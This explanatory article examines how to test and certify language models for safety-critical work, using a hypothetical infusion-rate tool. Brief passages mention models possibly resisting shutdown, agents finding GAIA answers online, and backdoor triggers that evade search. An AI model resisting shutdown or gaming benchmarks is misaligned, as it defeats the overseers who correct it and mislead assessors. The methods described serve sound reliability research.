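Ordinary software often fails visibly, by crashing, returning an error code or exceeding a time limit, and the system around it can respond, for example by stopping an infusion pump. A language model that misreads a clinical note still produces an infusion rate in the usual format and with the usual confident wording. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes how such errors spread when later software or a person treats confident wording as certainty, skips a check and then accepts the wrong statement as fact.

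A model could still be useful if its stated confidence indicated when it was likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, then measured the ratings' calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings have no discrimination because they can't be used to identify which fifth of its answers is wrong.

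Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has hardly changed, and in some of the newest models it has got worse. A discrimination score is the chance that a randomly picked success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Princeton's website, the model with the highest average success rate, 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54. A hospital that sent such a model's least confident proposals to a pharmacist would catch only slightly more errors than if it picked proposals at random.

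The wording of an answer may also give some indication of whether it is wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

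### Small error rates over many steps

Many uses of a language model involve a chain of steps that must all succeed. If a model makes an error with probability *p* at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 99.9% success per step, a model completes 10 steps about 99% of the time, 100 steps about 90% and 1,000 steps about 37%. To complete 1,000 steps 99.9% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in a million per step.

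The same arithmetic applies to the infusion tool. Suppose it makes three separate requests to the model for each note: to identify the drug, interpret the order and propose the infusion rate. If an error in any of them leads to a dangerous infusion rate, the three error rates must add up to less than one in a million, which leaves about one in three million for each.

The steps in a real task are neither independent nor equally important. *SABER* (2025) studied agents' errors on airline and retail tasks. Each additional error in an action that changed something, such as a booking, cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would reduce an 80% chance of success (odds of four to one) to about 24%. Errors in actions that only looked something up made little or no difference. Errors also became more common as the record of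 the conversation grew, because agents drifted from their role and acted on outdated conditions.

The simple formula is therefore too pessimistic if most errors are harmless or the agent notices and repairs them, and too optimistic if the error rate climbs as the task goes on. *SABER* is useful for a safety case because it shows that a few steps carry most of the risk. Designers can put their strongest checks on the steps that change something in the world, such as setting the pump's rate.

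### Whether more capable models will solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the capability of language models has improved faster than their reliability. Over the 24 months spanned by the models they studied, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. On GAIA the reliability score barely moved, and Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable there than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was always right would also be consistent, unaffected by wording and safe to trust, but they argue that current models are far from perfect.

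The individual measures changed in very different ways. The table compares three models on the 26 airline tasks, using data from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Compliance is the share of attempts in which the agent broke none of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity.

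| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration, discrimination and compliance improved greatly between the oldest model and the newest. Outcome consistency hardly changed, partly because of how it is calculated. Claude 3 Haiku scored well on it because it failed most tasks every time. If one agent fails a task in all five attempts and a better agent succeeds in four, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the better agent. Claude 3 Haiku also got a perfect score for paraphrases, but rewording can't do much harm to an agent that already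 fails four times out of five.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Its two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and only 26 of the tasks involve airlines. The researchers ran each set with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might have given different results. GPT-4o, which makes mistakes itself, judged whether agents had broken rules and how serious the harm was. The researchers also discovered that agents could get GAIA's answers, for example by finding copies online, and had to block three such routes. None of the scores is a failure probability. Rabanser and colleagues say that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer to agents, because it needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions.

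Newer results are more encouraging. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, accuracy and consistency rose together. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, success on single tries rose from 86% to 93%, and success on 16 tries in a row rose from 50% to 74%. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by one percentage point on single tries and by nine on the stricter 16-try measure. Rabanser and colleagues expect perfect accuracy to stay out of reach because benchmarks will keep getting harder as models improve. But a fixed job like reading infusion notes doesn't get harder, so models may eventually do it well enough.

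It is unclear how far language models are from being reliable enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% is about 22,000 times the infusion tool's target of one in a million, but the exam's questions were designed to cause mistakes, and most wrong answers would hurt nobody. The true rate for infusion notes could be much lower. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model met the target. A model that failed dangerously once in 10,000 requests, a hundred times too often for the infusion tool, would have about a 72% chance of completing an exam of the same length (3,264 answers) with no dangerous failures.

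## What a long run of tests without failure shows

If a model completes a test much longer than a few thousand questions without a dangerous failure, assessors can rule out lower failure rates than they could with a shorter test. Simple arithmetic gives the test length needed for any target rate. Engineers have used it for decades, mostly to show that testing can't support the strictest safety claims. Developers can run a language model millions of times quite cheaply, which removes one of the old obstacles, but someone still has to find millions of realistic cases and judge the answers.

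### The 3/n bound

Suppose a tool fails dangerously with probability *p* on each request, and the test requests are independent draws from real use. The chance that it handles *n* of them without a dangerous failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. When *np* = 3, this is about 5%. If *p* were 3/*n* or higher, a clean run of *n* requests would therefore happen at most about 5% of the time. An assessor who sees such a run can claim, with 95% confidence, that

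*p* < 3/*n*

After n tests without failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands in a row without failure. This supports a claim, with 99% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, as long as the test cases represent real use and the test oracle never misses a failure.

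The 95% confidence level means a tool that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing. Even a tool with a dangerous failure rate one-tenth of the target has a 26% chance of at least one dangerous failure during the run, which would fail the test, so a developer who wants to pass needs a tool much safer than the target requires. Good tools are more likely to pass a test that allows one failure, but that test needs about 4.7/*p* cases.

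An annex to IEC 61508 applies the same arithmetic to existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's figures. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the strict end of SIL 4 takes 300,000 demands without failure if the system acts rarely, or three billion hours without failure if it works continuously.

Daniels and Tudor think such calculations usually mislead, because software failures are systematic rather than random. Bishop and colleagues agree that the failures are systematic, but reply that nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger one or when those inputs will arrive, and that the probability describes this uncertainty.

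### Three million infusion notes

The infusion tool's target is a dangerous failure rate of one in a million requests, so the hospital group needs three million cases without a dangerous failure, equal to a year and a half of real use. If a clinician takes five minutes to read each note and judge the proposed rate, reviewing all the cases would take 250,000 hours, or 147 years for one person working 1,700 hours a year.

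At $100 an hour, the test would cost $25 million, which a large company could afford once. But Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to the software restarts the count, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 about four months apart. A hospital that wanted each new model would have to pay for the whole test again. If it kept the old model instead, its supplier would have to keep running that model unchanged.

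### A million years of flight testing

Aviation targets are far stricter. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure. The two NASA researchers calculated how long a test would have to run to see that one failure:

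| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take a failure-free run three times as long.

### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the test enough

When a program fails a test, developers normally find the bug, fix it and carry on testing. Reliability growth models estimate the latest version's reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures, so a long run of tests without failure might seem unnecessary.

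Testing finds the bugs that cause the most frequent failures first, so further testing improves reliability more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed the debugging of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Finding one of those bugs takes a very long test, and removing it barely improves the program.

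Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six experimental programs. In one, removing the first six bugs had cut the failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend to the flight target, which is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that takes ten inputs a second. To reach it, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

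These estimates generously assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can add a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run without failures. The problem is worse for a language model because developers repair it by changing the prompt or training it further, and either can alter its answers to notes it used to read correctly. The failures they find still help them improve the model, but the run without failures has to come after the last repair.

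### Systems that engineers can test faster than people use them

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs during a mission and can be tested quickly. A system that receives fewer inputs can have a higher failure probability on each one and still meet the same target for the mission. The expected time to find a failure is the time each test takes divided by the failure probability per input, so quick tests and a higher allowed probability can make the total manageable. In the next table, the target is still 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, and each test is assumed to take a tenth of a second.

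| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli didn't expect this to help much. Designers can't choose how often a flight control system needs inputs, slower systems usually take longer to process each one, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

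A language model that answers separate requests fits the exception well. The infusion tool is allowed to fail about 360 million times more often per input than the flight system. If each answer takes five seconds, a thousand copies of the model can answer three million notes in about four hours. A cloud provider can run the copies on many machines at once, so developers don't have to build them.

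The computing cost is also low. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, puts the cost of 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at about $0.95, including grading by a second model. At that rate, three million answers would cost about $250. Broadwater tested mostly small models, and hospital notes may be longer than those prompts. But even at a hundred times the price, the computing would cost a thousandth as much as the clinicians.

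Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour isn't equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. They describe a program that works correctly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because of a counter. This objection is serious for an agent that keeps a memory, or for a long conversation in which early mistakes affect later answers. It matters much less if the infusion tool starts every request afresh. The ordinary software around the model may still contain such a counter, but engineers can test that software with standard methods.

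In another of their examples, a program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Four hours of rapid testing would miss the same fault unless the test cases included a leap day.

There is no single failure rate at which testing stops being useful. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* puts the lowest failure rate that representative random testing can support at roughly 10⁻⁴, and other authors often quote similar figures as a general limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever proposing such a limit. Looking back after about twenty years, they wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is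 correct, now mattered more. Language models are an extreme case because they can be tested many times quickly, but it is hard to judge whether their outputs are correct.

### A million answers to the same few questions

Repeating prompts is the easiest way to get a large number of answers, but much of the uncertainty remains. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 notes a thousand times each and sees three million safe answers. If the model always misreads one note in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than its target, there is still about a 74% chance that none of those notes is among the 3,000 and the model passes. For systematic misreadings, *n* is the number of independent notes, so the test only supports a claim that the model misreads no more than one note in a thousand. Paraphrases of the same 3,000 notes have a similar weakness, since they share the originals' drugs, patients and clinical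 situations.

Broadwater tested how often four models fail when given the same prompts repeatedly. He used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, such as fraud and weapons. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each answer as safe, harmful, incoherent or lacking a clear refusal. Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 7.8%.

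A test with only three answers per prompt had given the two models similar safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability. But the number of answers can't alone explain why the longer test gave different results, because collecting more answers makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under his scoring rules, Gemma's labels from the longer test correspond to a score of about 0.88, which is too far below 0.978 to be chance, so something else about the two tests must have differed. Repeating prompts does show which ones a model handles inconsistently, and this can help a developer find weaknesses.

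The results also depend on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS. The ratio rises to eleven if answers without a clear refusal also count, and falls to two and a half if incoherent answers are added as well. Broadwater predicts incidents in service by multiplying the failure rates by the expected number of requests. For Gemma, the broadest definition gives about 19,500 incidents per 100,000 requests. That prediction holds only where people send requests like his 90 prompts. Even if a model had answered all 90 safely every time, the upper bound on its failure rate for a new prompt of the same kind would be 3/90, or about 3%.

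Testing the infusion tool requires three million separate notes, with each kind of note as common as it is in real use. The hospital group's archive is the obvious source, and eighteen months of records would be enough if next year's notes resemble last year's. The archive doesn't show which of the tool's proposals would be dangerous, so the hospital still has to grade them.

### What an imperfect grader does to the bound

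An automated grader could compare each proposed rate with the rate at which staff actually ran the pump, or use a second language model to judge the proposal. Clinicians would then read only the cases the grader flagged.

Suppose the grader misses a share *m* of the dangerous failures. The test then detects failures at a rate of *p*(1 − *m*), and a clean result puts a limit on that lower rate. The bound on the true failure probability becomes

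*p* < 3/(*n*(1 − *m*))

If a grader misses half the failures, the test needs twice as many cases, which is practical when answers are easy to generate. False alarms add more work because a clinician has to review them. The table shows the work for the infusion tool if the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and each review takes five minutes.

| Dangerous failures missed | Cases needed | False alarms | Review time |
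|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 million | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 20% | 3.75 million | 37,500 | 3,125 hours |
| 50% | 6 million | 60,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 90% | 30 million | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 99% | 300 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

A fairly good grader reduces the clinicians' work by a factor of eighty or so. One that misses 99% of failures saves them nothing.

Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number of cases needed. A tool that exactly met its target would produce about three dangerous failures in three million cases, so a reviewer might dismiss 10,000 false alarms for every real one. If the grader misses a fifth of the failures and tired reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of those it flags, the test catches 72% of the failures, and the hospital needs about 4.2 million cases instead of three million.

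All this requires knowing *m*. The hospital could plant dangerous proposals among the test cases and count how many the grader catches. If it plants 29 and the grader catches them all, *m* is below 10% with 95% confidence. Two claims at 95% confidence each guarantee only 90% confidence in both. Planted proposals may also be easier to spot than real ones. Broadwater checked his grader by reading 100 of its 72,620 judgements. Even if all 100 were right, up to 3% of the rest could be wrong, which is 30,000 times the infusion tool's target.

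The formula also assumes that misses are spread evenly over all kinds of failure. If the tool and the grader both take "hold heparin" to mean that the pump should keep running, the grader will approve every such mistake. For that kind of failure, *m* is 1, so no number of cases will reveal it. Comparing the tool with what nurses did is more likely to reveal these mistakes, because nurses are unlikely to misread the phrase the same way every time. But the archive contains rates that a doctor changed by telephone after writing the note, and each could set off a false alarm.

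### What prior evidence can add

Unlike the 3/*n* bound, a Bayesian calculation includes what an assessor knows before the test starts. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate seems (the prior), then uses the test results to revise those probabilities.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no idea how reliable a program is. After the program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

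*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and it would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. The formula also applies to requests. After three million test cases without a dangerous failure, the infusion tool would have a 60% chance of handling its first two million real requests without one. The remaining 40% chance of failure is consistent with passing the test, because the target allows an average of two failures a year.

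Favourable prior evidence raises these figures. In the simplest version of the calculation, it counts as *b* extra hours of running without failure, so *t*₀ becomes *b* + *t*₀ in both places. If an assessor wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand, the prior evidence has to count for the other 999,000. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that such an assessor would essentially have to believe the claim before the test began.

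A developer's record could justify some confidence in its next product, but less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini count a project as a success if the product actually met its reliability target. They show that if a development method has produced *n* successes in *n* projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product has an 8% chance of missing its target. For a language model with a target of one failure in a million cases, establishing a single success takes the three million test cases that the developer hoped to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a failure-free test improves confidence, but not dramatically.

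Small doubts do a lot of damage at strict targets. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is willing to state only one belief: that the failure probability is below *y*, with a remaining doubt *x*. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the system has a failure probability of *y* if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

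*x* + *y* − *xy*

An expert who is 99% sure that the infusion tool meets its one-in-a-million target has a doubt of 0.01. The worst case assumes that the tool always fails if it misses the target, which puts the probability of failure at just over 1%, or about 10,000 times the target. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since a few successful tests would rule out a tool that always fails. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives harsh results until the expert has extensive evidence of operation without failure.

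An assessor might also have reason to think that a program has no faults. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* includes that possibility in the prior, along with the assessor's view of how often the program would fail if it did have faults. The approach suits a short program that compares a dose with a fixed maximum. It is of little use for a language model, because nobody has good reason to think that one is free of faults.

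### A Bayesian method for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts these ideas to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the chance that a model will complete the next *n* tasks without a failure. It divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain. The assessor weights each domain and subdomain by its share of real use.

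Assessors seldom know exactly which prior to choose, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors. An assessor might say that a model probably succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and that this opinion should count as much as 30 to 100 observations. The method runs the calculation for many priors within the range and reports the highest and lowest results.

The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two sets of programming problems and two of reading questions. The expected chance of success on the next task was between about 0.80 and 0.87. A model with a 0.87 chance of success on each task would complete ten in a row only about a quarter of the time.

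The weights made a large difference for GPT-4o, which answered 91% of one set of reading questions correctly but only 55% of the other. It succeeds on about 87% of reading tasks if the easier set makes up nine tenths of its work, and about 59% if the harder set does. A single average score would not show this difference, so asking the assessor to state the operational profile improves on ordinary benchmarks.

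The choice of prior mattered much less. In a simulation with 1,900 test cases, changing the prior moved the central estimate by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the weights. With 19,000 cases, it moved the estimate by at most 0.13 points. That is reassuring for a system like the simulated one, which failed 41% of the time, because 1,900 cases contain hundreds of failures to learn from. If a system failed once in a million cases, 19,000 cases would probably contain no failures, and the prior would determine nearly the whole estimate. A prior worth 100 observations, or even 100,000, would hardly reduce the three million cases that the infusion tool needs.

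Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats tasks as independent, with a new session for each, and doesn't model scoring errors. They also note that language models have no specification from which to define a failure. The method can combine evidence carefully, but it depends on trustworthy grades and realistic weights as much as the 3/*n* bound does.

### Relaxing the target at Sizewell B

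The British nuclear industry faced a milder form of this problem in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues recount that the Sizewell B reactor's software-based protection system originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review found that the plant's other protection system, which was simpler and built from hardware, could support a stronger claim than the software. The software then had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and regulators accepted it based on how it was developed and extensive analysis of its code. After the reactor was licensed, a long series of representative tests supported the relaxed figure with high confidence.

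The same change would greatly shorten the test of the infusion tool. If an independent guard stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous proposals, the model could fail once in 10,000 requests and the whole system would still meet its target. Clinicians would have to judge 30,000 cases without finding a failure, instead of three million. At five minutes each, the 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours. The hospital would also need evidence that the guard stops 99% of the failures this particular model produces.

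## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how close each pass came to failing. Suppose the infusion tool proposes a safe rate for each of two notes, but would have proposed a dangerous one once in 200 tries for the first note and once in ten billion for the second. The first pass was a near miss, and knowing that would be useful to an assessor even though the tool didn't fail. In roughly the last two years, researchers have developed ways to measure near misses in language models and use them to calculate how often failures should occur. These methods could greatly reduce the number of test cases needed, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

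### A probability for each input

When a language model picks its tokens partly by chance, every input has some probability of producing a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the input's elicitation probability. One way to measure it is to run the same input many times and count the bad answers.

The other way doesn't require the model to fail. Software can calculate the chance of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. If the infusion tool has to enter its rate as a number, a tester could add up the probabilities of all the dangerous rates for the stop note and find, say, a total of one in a million. This works only for answers that the tester can list. If the model reasons at length first, a single calculation isn't enough, because the answer depends on reasoning that differs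 from run to run.

Many requests have a small probability of getting a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always taking the most probable token. When it answered each one 10,000 times with normal sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

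### Forecasting from the ten worst inputs

Jones and colleagues use the probabilities from a small test to forecast the worst input in a much larger set. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log *p*)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, and one in 10,000 gives −2.22, so a higher score means a more dangerous input. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, says that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a score *Q* falls along a straight line when *Q* is high enough:

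log(share above *Q*) = *aQ* + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst input in a set of *n* should be about where the share above *Q* is 1/*n*, which gives log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*. Since log(1/*n*) is the same as −log *n*,

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign in front of *b*, which appears to be a slip.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 notes, and the fitted line says that one note in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous rate, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The line through those two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.52. For 100,000 notes, log *n* is 11.51, so *Q* is −1.41. Converting that score back gives a probability of about 1.7%. (With the printed sign, it would be 99.6%.)

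| Number of notes | Forecast chance of a dangerous rate on the worst note |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Averaged over all notes, this line implies about 1.3 dangerous proposals per million requests, slightly more than the tool's target allows. If the tool had answered each of the 1,000 notes once, it would almost certainly have passed, and the 3/*n* bound would have shown only that its failure rate was below three in a thousand.

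The forecast depends heavily on the few notes that determine the line. If the second point were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 notes would drop from one in 60 to about one in 3,000. The average would fall to roughly one dangerous proposal in ten million requests, and the tool would appear to meet its target comfortably.

### How accurate the forecasts were

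In the main experiments, one model wrote 100,000 requests for harmful technical information on each of 19 subjects. For each request, Jones and colleagues then calculated the probability that a Claude model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

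Across all the test sizes and models tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test requests to about 20 with 1,000.

Jones and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores, and its underestimates tended to be larger. Typical inputs are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones. But even the better method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, and a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is.

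The measure most relevant to a certifier is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every request in a set once. The method's forecasts of this chance, made from 1,000 requests for sets of up to 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, and the bell curve's by more than 300.

The researchers also tried more ordinary inputs. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about whether it would take an undesirable action, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had raised the probability above one half. In those cases the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

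Measuring the probability of a single sentence misses all the other ways to say the same harmful thing. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and counted those that contained a key term. Sometimes no request in the test set produced the term in more than 50% of its answers, but the worst request in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. However, sampling takes much more compute than calculating one probability, and a few hundred answers are too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

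### Sampling from a model altered to fail

Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating the probability of rare events with fewer samples. The tester collects answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model does. The tester scores each dangerous answer as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and each safe answer as zero. The average score estimates the real model's failure probability.

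For example, suppose the altered model gives a dangerous answer in 100 of 1,000 tries, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The real model's estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Observing 100 such failures in the real model would take about 100 million tries.

Angell and colleagues made the altered model by first finding a direction in the original's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates harmful answers from safe ones. They then pushed the activations in that direction as the model wrote. On the 313 harmful requests, 500 to 1,000 answers from the altered models gave about the same estimates as 10,000 from the originals. A clinician would have 10 to 20 times fewer answers to judge, which matters more to the hospital than the reduction in computing.

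The altered model also produces a large collection of failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, separates estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they are like. A developer trying to fix the infusion tool may find the exploration more useful.

Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate without any warning sign. If the real model has two kinds of dangerous failure and the altered model produces only one of them in practice, the estimate leaves out the other. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which many suppliers don't give their customers. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models that don't reason before answering.

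Their estimates also varied enormously with wording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹² to the original and 1.5 × 10⁻³ to the worst rewording, 300 million times higher. No practical number of runs could confirm the smaller figure, but in sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. Even a precise estimate for one version of the stop note would therefore be little help in estimating the risk for the others.

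Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten set to forecast the worst request in the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well. But they split the set at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both parts. The hospital would face a harder task, because next year's notes won't all be rewordings of this year's.

### When the inputs are rare, not the outputs

If the infusion tool always picks the most probable token, its answer to a given note is almost deterministic, so nearly all the uncertainty is about which notes it will receive. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which started much of the current work on it.

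They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them strings of random tokens drawn from sources such as English words or Python code. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the model picking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that the models picked between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To learn the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, too few for the model to pick most of the chosen tokens even once.

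Two of their methods use importance sampling, which means they search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then correct the estimate for the bias this introduces. A third method can produce an estimate without finding a failing input. It records the model's final activations for many inputs and splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. If the parts are independent, the first part of any record can be paired with the second part of any other, so 65,536 records yield about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

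Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but Wu and Hilton point out a case where it would fail completely. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into an apparently random string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet we can easily estimate the probability of getting that string, about one in 2²⁵⁶, by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only after a hidden trigger could pose a similar difficulty, since a search might never find the trigger.

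### One tiny probability as a product of larger ones

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) cites Kahn and Harris (1951) for the method. The tester needs a score that shows how close a case is to failing, and sets a series of rising levels, the last of which is failure itself. The failure probability is then

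P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the level before)

At each level, the software discards the cases that fell short, copies the rest to restore the original number, and changes the copies slightly at random while keeping them above the level. Then it raises the level and repeats. If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, the product is one in a billion, and 1,000 cases are enough to measure each step reasonably well.

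It is hard to make small random changes to text, because replacing one word can change the whole meaning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead change the model's activations, which are numbers and can be adjusted by tiny amounts. Their score is the margin by which the model's output value for the target token exceeds the highest value for any other token. They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's three models, over the same range of probabilities, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

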